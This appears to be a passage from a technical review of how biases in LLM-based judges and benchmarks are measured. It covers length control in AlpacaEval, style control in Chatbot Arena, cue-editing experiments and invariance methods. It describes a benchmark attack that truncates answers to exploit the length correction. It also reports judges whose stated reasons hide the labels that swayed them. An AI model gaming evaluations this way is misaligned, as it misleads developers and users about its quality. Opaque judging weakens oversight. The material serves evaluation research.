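A judge that sees only cues can still have a truth force above zero. Suppose a variant of grader B sees only cues, which together predict quality with a multiple correlation of .90, and weights them optimally. Its mark is .74 times the best prediction of quality from the cues, plus noise, which again gives an achievement of .60. If the researcher records only length, the regression gives a truth force of .55 and a cue force of .09, so .05 of the accuracy is indirect. If the researcher records every cue, the truth force is zero and all .60 is indirect.

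As in the lens model, the result depends on which cues the researcher records. The original grader B is an exception, because its rule contains quality itself and its truth force stays at .60 however many cues there are. A regression with a few convenient cues can't show whether real judges resemble the variant or the original.

### Adjusting rankings when nobody has recorded the truth

Language-model judges often grade open-ended answers that have no gold label, such as travel plans or advice on a cover letter. Developers still want to know whether a chatbot does well on a leaderboard because its answers are good or because they are long. They use a similar regression, but replace the truth term with the identity of the model that wrote the answer.

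#### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

Length had a large effect on this figure. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with itself, which should give a win rate of 50%. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

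Their remedy is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that the judge prefers the tested model's answer:

p = logistic(θ + φ·tanh(ΔL/s) + ψ·γ)

θ is the general strength of the tested model relative to the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the weight of length. The tanh function flattens at both ends, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, where γ is the difficulty of the instruction and ψ is the tested model's sensitivity to it.

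The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. For each model separately, estimate θ, φ and ψ from its comparisons with the baseline.
3. Set the length term to zero, calculate p for every instruction and take the average.

Suppose that θ is −.5, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its predicted chance of winning is logistic(−.5 + .76), or 56%. Removing the length term lowers this to logistic(−.5), or 38%, which is an estimate of how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

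The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate now varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when Dubois and colleagues changed the instruction about length. Models with short answers gained most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places in the ranking.

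Agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, also improved, from a rank correlation of .94 to .98 across 38 models. But the difference had a p-value of .07, and the voters may themselves favour longer answers. If they do, closer agreement with their votes can't show that the adjustment removed only bias.

Dubois and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits the correction for length. A developer cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers nearly always lose, and a simple regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

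They countered the attack by penalising large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only then to length. This lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate. When the bad answers are also the short ones, the data do not determine how much of the result is due to quality and how much to length, so the split depends on the penalty.

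Dubois and colleagues use the terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" differently from West and Kenny. Their direct effect runs from the identity of the model to the verdict without passing through length. It includes real quality and anything else about the model that appeals to the judge, such as its use of lists. If a model's answers are longer because they contain a necessary explanation, the length adjustment may remove part of the credit for that explanation.

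The published leaderboard dates from March 2024, and newer models have long surpassed the versions of GPT-4 used as baseline and judge. The method is now mainly of historical interest as a template for later adjustments.

#### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In Chatbot Arena, a visitor sends a request to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The standard way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and sets the probability that the left-hand model wins at logistic(β_left − β_right). *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four style features to this regression: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

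Each feature enters the regression as a relative difference, (left − right) ÷ (left + right), which the group then rescales. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) is therefore a relative difference of only .02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but .33 between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

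| Weight of each feature | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four features included | .249 | .031 | .024 | .019 |
| Formatting only | – | .111 | .044 | .056 |
| Length only | .267 | – | – | – |

If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a length weight of .249 would raise the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. The weight on lists falls from .111 to .031 when length is added to the regression, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

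Small weights could still move a model many places in a crowded ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone raised it only two, even though length had the strongest influence on votes overall.

LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality. It gave the example of an answer to a reasoning question, which may be both longer and better because it sets out the intermediate steps. The group said it wanted to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. LMArena's later post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and emotional tone, from very negative to very positive, to the analysis. The same caution applies there, since a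 positive tone may also correlate with better answers.

Style control is still in use. Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, published leaderboard data in 2026 that include versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but not for coding, images or video. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control in its leaderboard method.

#### What the missing truth term costs

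We can calculate what these regressions would report if graders A and B were the ones rating the chatbots. A term for the model holds the model's average quality fixed, but some of its answers are still better than others. Suppose that, among the answers of any one model, quality rises by .5 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length. The weight of length in the regression is then b + .5t:

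- Grader A: .4 + (.5 × .4) = .60
- Grader B: 0 + (.5 × .6) = .30

These weights measure the graders' cue use, not their cue reliance. Grader B has no preference for length, but the regression would still lower a model's score by .30 if its answers were one standard deviation longer than average. The regression would recover the correct weights, .40 and 0, only if a given model's longer answers were no better than its shorter ones. The votes give no way to tell whether this is true.

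The truth term also provides an independent check on whether a judge prefers good answers at all. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared language-model judges' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation. Adjusting for style using only the judges' preferences could not have revealed this.

#### Length as a carrier of information

Longer answers may deserve to win because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, where they assume that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language, and does not depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, and tends to grow with length. They measure it by the answer's conditional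 entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

They tested this with GPT-4 as both author and judge. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version's win rate against the original fell below 50%, so the judge did not simply reward length. Answers written to be biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic also lost, although their information mass was similar to the original's. Requests for more detail raised both information mass and win rate, and requests for brevity lowered both.

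The experiments fit the assumption, but they don't establish that the two parts add up to quality in any sense independent of the judge. Hu and colleagues define quality as what the judge prefers and desirability as the probability that the judge accepts the answer. The decomposition therefore describes the sources of the verdict but leaves open whether the extra information was worth having.

Hu and colleagues also proposed AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead of correcting for length afterwards. GPT-4 wrote the references in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 under three prompts, the last of which asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

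| Win rate (%) | Concise | Detailed | Detailed, relevant and logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reference, human votes | 10.8 | 61.6 | 66.7 |
| Usual reference, GPT-4 judge | 16.0 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
| Usual reference, GPT-4 judge with length control | 35.2 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| Reference of similar length, human votes | 29.6 | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| Reference of similar length, GPT-4 judge | 28.4 | 55.4 | 57.8 |

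Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable, because it differs from the human votes in the first row by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair, because the length-controlled rate estimates the win rate at equal length, while those voters saw answers of unequal length. The human votes on answers of similar length are a better standard, although the reference answers differ. The length-controlled figures differ from those votes by about 6, 2 and 10 points. AdapAlpaca's own figures are within about one point, so they are still closer to the human votes.

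The first two rows also show that human votes for GPT-4 rose by 51 points between the concise and the detailed answers, while the judge's preference rose by 50. On this evidence, the judge favoured long, detailed answers no more than people did. Nobody had recorded the true quality of the answers, so we can't tell whether both were biased or both were right.

Matching lengths also reduced the apparent benefit of a training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. In three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model, DPO made answers about 40 to 45% longer. It raised win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 3.2 to 7.0 points against references of similar length. Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained when measured in points, but 53% to 67% remained on the log-odds scale, which the regressions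 above use, because the models started from higher win rates when lengths were matched. On either scale, length did not explain all of the improvement.

Matching answers by length also has drawbacks. Hu and colleagues note that writing a reference answer to a fixed length may change its meaning or quality. Answers of equal length can also leave little room for the extra information they treat as part of quality.

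In a further test, ten reward models all gave GPT-4's detailed answers the highest average score and its concise answers the lowest. Hu and colleagues present this as length bias, but they also say that the detailed answers contained more information. To separate the effects of length and information, one would need to have the reward models score answers that differ in length but not in content, such as the triple copies that Hu and colleagues gave to the GPT-4 judge.

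## Changing the cue and watching the verdict: experimental methods

Hu and colleagues repeated an answer three times and showed the result to a GPT-4 judge. This changed the answer's length but kept its content, which no regression on existing answers can do. Cue reliance concerns what would happen if only the cue were different, so experimenters argue that the direct way to measure it is to change the cue and judge the item again.

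For example, a researcher can tell grader A from grader B just by padding an essay with worthless words. The padding doesn't change the essay's quality or its other cues, so the researcher needs neither a gold label nor a complete list of those cues.

### The procedure

Ye, Wang and colleagues set out a widely used version of the method in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025). Their framework, CALM, tests language models for 12 suspected biases, mostly by asking them which of two answers is better. An experiment of this kind has five steps:

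1. Show the judge the original pair of answers and record its verdict.
2. Change one cue. Some edits are fixed sentences, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer answer B. For others, a language model rewrites an answer to make it longer, for example, or angrier.
3. Check that the edit changed nothing else that matters.
4. Show the judge the edited pair and, separately, the original pair again.
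5. Compare how many verdicts changed after the edit with how many changed on repetition alone.

Ye and colleagues call the share of verdicts that survive the edit the *robustness rate*, and the share that survive repetition the *consistency rate*.

Researchers handle the third step in different ways. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues use a second model to check each edited pair, and discard the pair if the edit has reversed which answer is better. They also object to counting every wrong verdict as a bias, because a judge that overlooks a mistake in an answer's reasoning has misjudged the answer's quality rather than followed an irrelevant cue.

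For the fifth step, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) subtracts the robustness rate from the consistency rate. The difference, which the paper calls the *excess*, equals the share of verdicts that change after the edit minus the share that change on repetition. If 10% of verdicts change on repetition and 18% change after the edit, the excess is 8 points.

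The excess works well for consistent judges but can fail badly for noisy ones. Suppose grader A passes every essay it marks above the mean, and a researcher pads each of 100 essays by one standard deviation of length. The noise in A's marks may be fixed for each essay, so that A always gives the same text the same mark, or it may change with each reading.

| Grader A, per 100 essays | Noise fixed for each essay | New noise at every reading |
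|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change on repetition | 0 | 34 |
| Verdicts that change after padding | 16 | 35 |
| Excess | 16 | 1 |
| Net rise in the number of passes | 16 | 16 |

In the second column, padding turns about 25 fails into passes and 10 passes into fails, whereas repetition changes about 17 verdicts in each direction. The total numbers of changed verdicts are almost equal, so the excess nearly vanishes even though padding helps just as much as before. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the excess can slightly understate the bias of an inconsistent judge. The understatement is severe for a judge as noisy as this one, but the judges they tested were much more consistent.

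The net change avoids this problem because random changes in the two directions cancel on average, but it misses a cue that helps some items and harms others equally.

### Answers with false labels

Some experiments leave the answers unchanged and add a false statement about where they came from. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The researchers labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. They then swapped the labels without reordering the texts, so any preference for the first position was the same in both arrangements.

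On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer carried the newer date and in 42% when it carried the older one, a shift of 30 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash shifted by 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash by 4. Authorship labels also had an effect. GPT-4o favoured a supposed expert over an unknown source by 18 points on the factual questions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured human over machine authorship by 22 points on the stories.

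The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that change, but the figures it reports are net differences. If 40 verdicts moved towards the newer label and 10 moved away from it, the reported figure would be 30, although 50 verdicts had changed. The reported shifts are therefore lower bounds on the number of changed verdicts. Small shifts may also be due to chance. Even if Gemini's 4-point shift came from only four changed verdicts, all in the same direction, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

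In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to six judges and to labels about the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. They also counted how often a judge's written reasons mentioned the label. The table shows the results for the stories. A positive shift favours the newer text or the educated author.

| Judge | Date: shift (points) | Date: reasons mention label (%) | Education: shift (points) | Education: reasons mention label (%) |
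|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they should not count as an independent replication. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, with shifts between about −6 and +4 points.

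In the 2025 experiments, the judges never mentioned a label in their reasons. In the later experiments they sometimes did, mostly on the factual questions, where Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%. But a mention is not good evidence of influence. On the factual questions, Gemma also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, although the ethnicity label shifted their verdicts by only 0 and −3 points respectively. Anyone who relied on the written reasons would have missed Claude-3-Haiku's 71-point preference for newer stories and suspected Gemma of an ethnic preference that its verdicts did not show.

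### A margin for calling an effect a bias

Lukassen and colleagues report more recent results and use a stricter rule for what counts as a bias. They used twelve tests, most of them from CALM, to compare eight *typed decision models* with seven ordinary language-model judges, five of them from 2026. Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and most of the eight are language models fine-tuned for this purpose.

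An excess counts as a bias only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points. For example, an excess of 8 points is a bias if its interval runs from 6 to 10, but unclear if it runs from 3 to 13. Lukassen and colleagues admit the 5-point margin is a judgement call and also report results for margins of 2 and 10 points.

Each of the eight typed models showed a bias in three to eight tests, and all of them were biased by the order of the answers and by emotional tone. Solar Decide had the fewest biases, but on one of the two sets of questions it changed about one verdict in ten when given the same questions again. The resulting intervals were so wide that seven of its twelve tests were inconclusive.

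Correcting for repetition also changed the comparison between the two kinds of judge. The median typed model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests when measured by the robustness rate alone, but in only three when measured by the excess. The typed models had looked better mainly because they rarely changed a verdict by chance.

None of the five 2026 language models showed a bias towards a famous model's name, a claimed majority or a particular position. All five were biased against padding when it was added to the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, had rewarded padding.

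A test can miss this kind of penalty if it adds the cue only to the worse answer, as CALM does with its fake citations. The typed models penalised these citations, so the median model's accuracy rose from .66 to .81, which looks like resistance to bias. When Lukassen and colleagues put the citations on the better answer, accuracy fell to .41.

The experiment also included a control for the effect of adding any text at all. Notes assigning an identity to one of the assistants, such as "female" or "refugee", had a median excess of 3 points among the typed models. A note describing the assistant as a software engineer had an excess of 4 points. So the small effect came from the presence of a note rather than the identity it named.

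### Why a cue may change only the close calls

In most of these tests, the cues mainly changed verdicts that the typed models were unsure of. About 30% of verdicts changed when the original probability was below .6, but only 3% when it was above .9.

When reliance is measured by the share of verdicts that change, the result depends on how many items are near the pass mark as well as on the judge. With fixed noise, padding raises every mark from Grader A by .40. This changes 16 verdicts in 100 when the pass mark is at the mean, but only 3 when it is two standard deviations higher.

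Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the two. Language models sometimes answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it. To find out what a model thinks of the action without using a yes-or-no question, Huang had each of ten models rate the options in moral dilemmas on 24 differently worded scales. The ratings give a stance θ between −1 and 1, where 0 means that the model is undecided. The probability of favouring a given option is then

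p = logistic((θ ± m)/s)

The sign depends on how the question is framed. The *offset* m is how far the framing moves the model along the stance scale. Huang calls s *decisiveness*, although a smaller s means the answer switches more abruptly between the two options.

If m is .2 and s is .1, an undecided model favours the option 88% of the time under one framing and 12% under the other. A model with a stance of .5 favours it 99.9% and 95.3% of the time. The offset is the same size in both cases, but a researcher using easy dilemmas would hardly notice it.

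Three models with an average framing effect near zero turned out to be quite different:

- GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, was robust. Its offset was only −.03, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so an effect had every chance to appear.
- Gemini 3 Flash found only three of the dilemmas close. The fit attributes its flat average to two offsets that worked against each other, one towards the word "no" and one towards whichever option came first.
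- Claude Opus 5, at maximum reasoning, was so decisive (s = .03) that the data could not establish its offset precisely.

These estimates rest on only 18 dilemmas and on the assumption that one logistic curve describes all of a model's answers.

Huang also found a preference that the usual check cannot detect. When Huang alternated between asking about approval and opposition, GPT-5.6-Luna, without extended reasoning, showed almost no preference for the word "yes" (−.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). In a yes-or-no question, however, the word "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict. Huang therefore replaced the words with the letters A and B, and varied their meaning and order. The model then showed a preference of +.42 for the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it.

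### Why staying the same is not enough

A judge that always returns the same verdict passes every test described so far. It ignores length, labels and tone, and it ignores quality too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two things:

- *Invariance*, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged.
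- *Construct sensitivity*, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict.

A judge that never changes its verdict scores S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes it after any edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Neither score limits the other, so R can't be inferred from a high S. Averaging the two scores would give both of these useless judges .5.

The task was to judge whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's *scope*, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others raised its *strength* by removing a hedge such as "may", deleting a condition or adding a word such as "substantially". The neutral edits changed formatting, tone, word order or length.

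One language model generated the edits and another checked them, but people made the final decision on whether the correct verdict had changed. Three annotators independently labelled all 478 edits without knowing which sentence in a pair was the edited one. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of the edits on average. Chen and colleagues excluded any type of edit on which agreement fell below .75, and individual edits that most annotators did not read as intended. This left 246 of 288 meaningful edits and 96 of 190 neutral ones.

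The human check revealed a problem with the padding edits. The generating model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which made claims the evidence did not support. In a first batch of 46 length edits, most annotators thought that 67% had changed the strength of the claim. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about which additions were neutral. Chen and colleagues excluded both types of length edit, so their measure of invariance does not cover length.

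Chen and colleagues tested seven judges over four domains. Each judge gave a graded score, and they chose a cut-off at which its invariance was at least .90. Without this step, a judge that changes its verdict in response to almost any change would look sensitive. On average, invariance was .945 and construct sensitivity only .319. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, at .561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at .093.

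All seven judges detected changes of scope more often than changes of strength (38.3% against 26.2% overall). They did worst on removed hedges, which changed 21.0% of verdicts, compared with 5.5% for neutral edits. The abstract reports that asking for accuracy has opposite effects on scope and strength, but the paper lists that experiment as not yet carried out.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a judge with high invariance and low sensitivity is measuring something other than what it should. Grader B illustrates a less damning possible explanation. Suppose its noise is fixed for each essay and the pass mark is at the mean. A researcher takes essays up to one standard deviation below average quality and improves each by one standard deviation, so that all of them now deserve to pass.

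| | Invariance under padding | Sensitivity to better quality |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | .84 | .19 |
| Grader B | 1.00 | .29 |

Grader B responds only to quality and noise, yet its verdict changes for just 29% of these essays. Many of the others were already above the pass mark because of noise, or remain below it. A judge with low sensitivity may therefore be measuring the right thing imprecisely. The profile still ranks grader B above grader A on both counts, while their achievement scores are equal and so can't separate them.

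### When an edit changes more than the cue

The main objection to experiments of this kind is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed model fell from 99% to 42%. But the better answer was better because it was clearer, and an emotional rewrite may also make it less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall is due to tone.

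#### Rewriting twice

The rewriting model tends to make some unwanted changes regardless of its instructions. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typing errors. If a reward model scores correct spelling higher, comparing an original with a rewrite meant to change only its tone will mix the effects of tone and spelling.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this problem by rewriting every text twice, first to change the tone and then to change it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Both rewrites have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling.

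Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a positive tone and 1 point for corrected spelling, and the original reviews contain spelling errors.

| | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten back | Effect of tone, one rewrite | Effect of tone, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative review | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Positive review | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Two rewrites give the correct answer for both reviews. With one rewrite, the errors have opposite signs and would cancel in a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If 80% of the reviews were negative, the average would be 2.6.

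Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to that of the other features. The paper does not claim that these assumptions always hold.

The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model that lengthens an answer may add information, and one that shortens it may remove some. The two rewrites would then differ in information as well as length. Rewriting twice cancels out changes that the rewriter makes whether it is lengthening or shortening, but it can't separate two features that the rewriter always changes together.

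#### Texture and shape in images

Image recognition researchers have a similar dispute over how to alter cues. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and convolutional neural networks, then the standard image classifiers, on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly identified the images by shape, while the networks mostly identified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture.

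Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the images and the procedure. The added textures also carried colours and pieces of outline from the second object. They covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more space than shape. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have directed them towards shape.

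Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture by blurring surface detail, and shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disturbs the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local parts.

| Share of original accuracy retained | Texture weakened | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
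| ResNet50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | – | – | 65% |
| 20 human participants | – | – | 76% |

By this measure, the older network depended mainly on local shape, and better training reduced that dependence considerably. But the edits were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical blurring filter left about half of the texture (.52), while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape (.18). A network could keep 80% of its accuracy by using the remaining texture. Most of the images were also those a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, so they may have been unusually easy to recognise from whatever remained.

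The two experiments also measure different things, since a conflict between cues shows which one prevails when they disagree, while removing a cue shows how much accuracy depends on it. If length no longer varied between essays, grader A's achievement would fall only from .60 to .49, because its marks would still depend on quality. Yet if one essay is a standard deviation better than another and also a standard deviation shorter, grader A on average gives them the same mark. A cue can decide such conflicts even when a judge could do fairly well without it, so a judge that prefers texture in the 2019 images could still be accurate on blurred images.

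Burgert and colleagues applied the same approach in other fields, and the results again differed. Models for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

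## Counting as accuracy only what holds across environments

Burgert and colleagues' image experiments depended on whether an edit had changed one cue or several. Other methods leave the items unedited and compare environments in which the cue relates differently to the truth. Suppose longer essays tend to be better in one school but not in another. A grader that relies on length will do worse in the second school, while one that responds to quality can work in both. On this view, only the agreement that holds across environments counts as accuracy.

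### The case for stability

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the idea with a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the classifier learns to rely on the background and fails on a cow on a beach. A single collection of photographs gives no evidence that the animal's shape is a more reliable cue. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture, and 90% in another's, the link between cows and pasture differs between the countries while cows look the same in both. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which destroys this evidence.

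Arjovsky and colleagues also give a numerical example, in which the truth Y depends on X₁, and X₂ is a cue that depends on Y:

X₁ = noise with variance v

Y = X₁ + noise with variance v

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance v differs between environments. A regression of Y on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(v + 1) and X₂ a weight of v/(v + 1). The table shows these weights for two environments.

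| Rule for predicting Y | Weight of X₁ | Weight of X₂ | Mean squared error, v = 10 | Mean squared error, v = .1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 0 | 10 | .10 |
| Both, fitted where v = 10 | .09 | .91 | .91 | .83 |
| Both, fitted where v = .1 | .91 | .09 | 8.3 | .09 |

Within either environment, the best rule uses the cue, X₂. But when tested where v = .1, the rule fitted where v = 10 has eight times the error of the rule based on X₁ alone. If somebody set X₂ to arbitrary values, as a pupil does by padding an essay, the error of any rule that uses X₂ could grow without limit. Only the rule based on X₁ alone keeps the same weights in every environment.

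Lopez-Paz (2026) makes the philosophical case in *Against All Likelihood*, following Robert Nozick in holding that objective facts are those that stay the same under every admissible change of perspective or circumstances. A language model trained on many repetitions of the claim that Berlin is the capital of France will assign it a high probability, but we would believe it only if newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers independently agreed.

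Someone comparing environments needs to know only where each item came from and doesn't have to choose which cues to record or edit. The comparison could therefore, in principle, expose a cue nobody had thought of.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical test:

1. Choose a set of possible predictors of the outcome, such as an essay's clarity and its length.
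2. Test whether a single regression on them fits every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one, and discard the sets that fail.
4. Keep only the predictors that appear in every set that passed.

The test relies on the fact that an outcome depends on its full set of direct causes in the same way whatever changes elsewhere, provided that nobody interferes with the outcome itself. That set should therefore pass the test, so any predictor found in every passing set must be a direct cause.

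Peters and colleagues applied the test to gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when the experimenters had intervened on other genes than when they had not, so the empty set failed. Peters and colleagues found no significant difference after accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the set containing that gene passed.

The procedure is cautious. If the environments do not differ and the data are normally distributed, every set passes, including the empty one, so the procedure selects no predictors. It can also reject the right answer, as in the numerical example above, where even X₁ alone fails because the spread of the errors changes with v. The number of sets doubles with each additional predictor, so the method cannot be used on images with thousands of pixels.

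### Invariant risk minimisation and the coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could learn stable features from raw data. Their model turns each item into an internal representation and then applies a final rule to make a prediction. The representation is invariant if the same final rule is the best one in every environment. The practical version of *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) trains the model to minimise the following quantity, summed over the training environments:

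error + λ × (rate at which the error changes when all scores are scaled up or down)²

If colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, a model that relies on colour should give more confident scores in the first. No single scale for the scores suits both environments, so the model is penalised for using colour. λ sets the size of the penalty.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested this idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were reversed at random, so a model that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. Each picture was then coloured red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in the first training environment, 90% in the second and only 10% in the test environment.

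| Accuracy (%) | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale pictures | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

The model that relied on colour looks almost 17 points better than the IRM model if accuracy is measured only in the training environments. IRM removed most of that reliance without any information that colour was the problem, although the greyscale model, which had no colour input, still did better.

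The designers had decided in advance which feature would be stable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions in which the relation between colour and label stays constant, and the practical method failed most clearly there. Even a method that worked perfectly would have learned to rely on colour in these versions. Stability across environments therefore doesn't show that a feature is the quality we want to judge. If raters in every school favour long essays, a grader that copies this preference will pass a test of stability.

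### Counterfactual invariance

A predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to a cue if its output would have been the same whatever value the cue had taken. Grader B is invariant to length in this sense, and grader A is not. Experimenters test for this property by editing single items. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* and found that the pattern an invariant predictor leaves in unedited data depends on the causal structure of that data.

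Sometimes the true value causes the text. A film reviewer has an opinion and writes a review to express it, and an able pupil writes a good essay. An invariant judge's scores are then unrelated to the cue among items with the same true value, though they may still be related to it overall. For example, Grader B's marks correlate .30 with length across all essays, but not at all among equally good ones. In the truth-and-bias model, the cue force is zero.

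In other cases the text causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. A positive tone may go with helpful votes for an unrelated reason, for example because books get more positive reviews and book buyers vote "helpful" more readily. An invariant predictor's scores then have no relation to tone *across all reviews*, so it is cue use that should be zero. Invented figures for 200 positive and 200 negative reviews show why the other check would mislead:

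| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Informative and voted helpful | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Uninformative and voted helpful | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Informative share of those voted helpful | 64% | 83% |

A predictor that selects exactly the informative reviews ignores tone and selects half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. But among reviews voted helpful, it selects a larger share of the negative ones, because positive reviews needed less information to be voted helpful. A researcher who compared only reviews with the same votes would wrongly report a bias against positive reviews.

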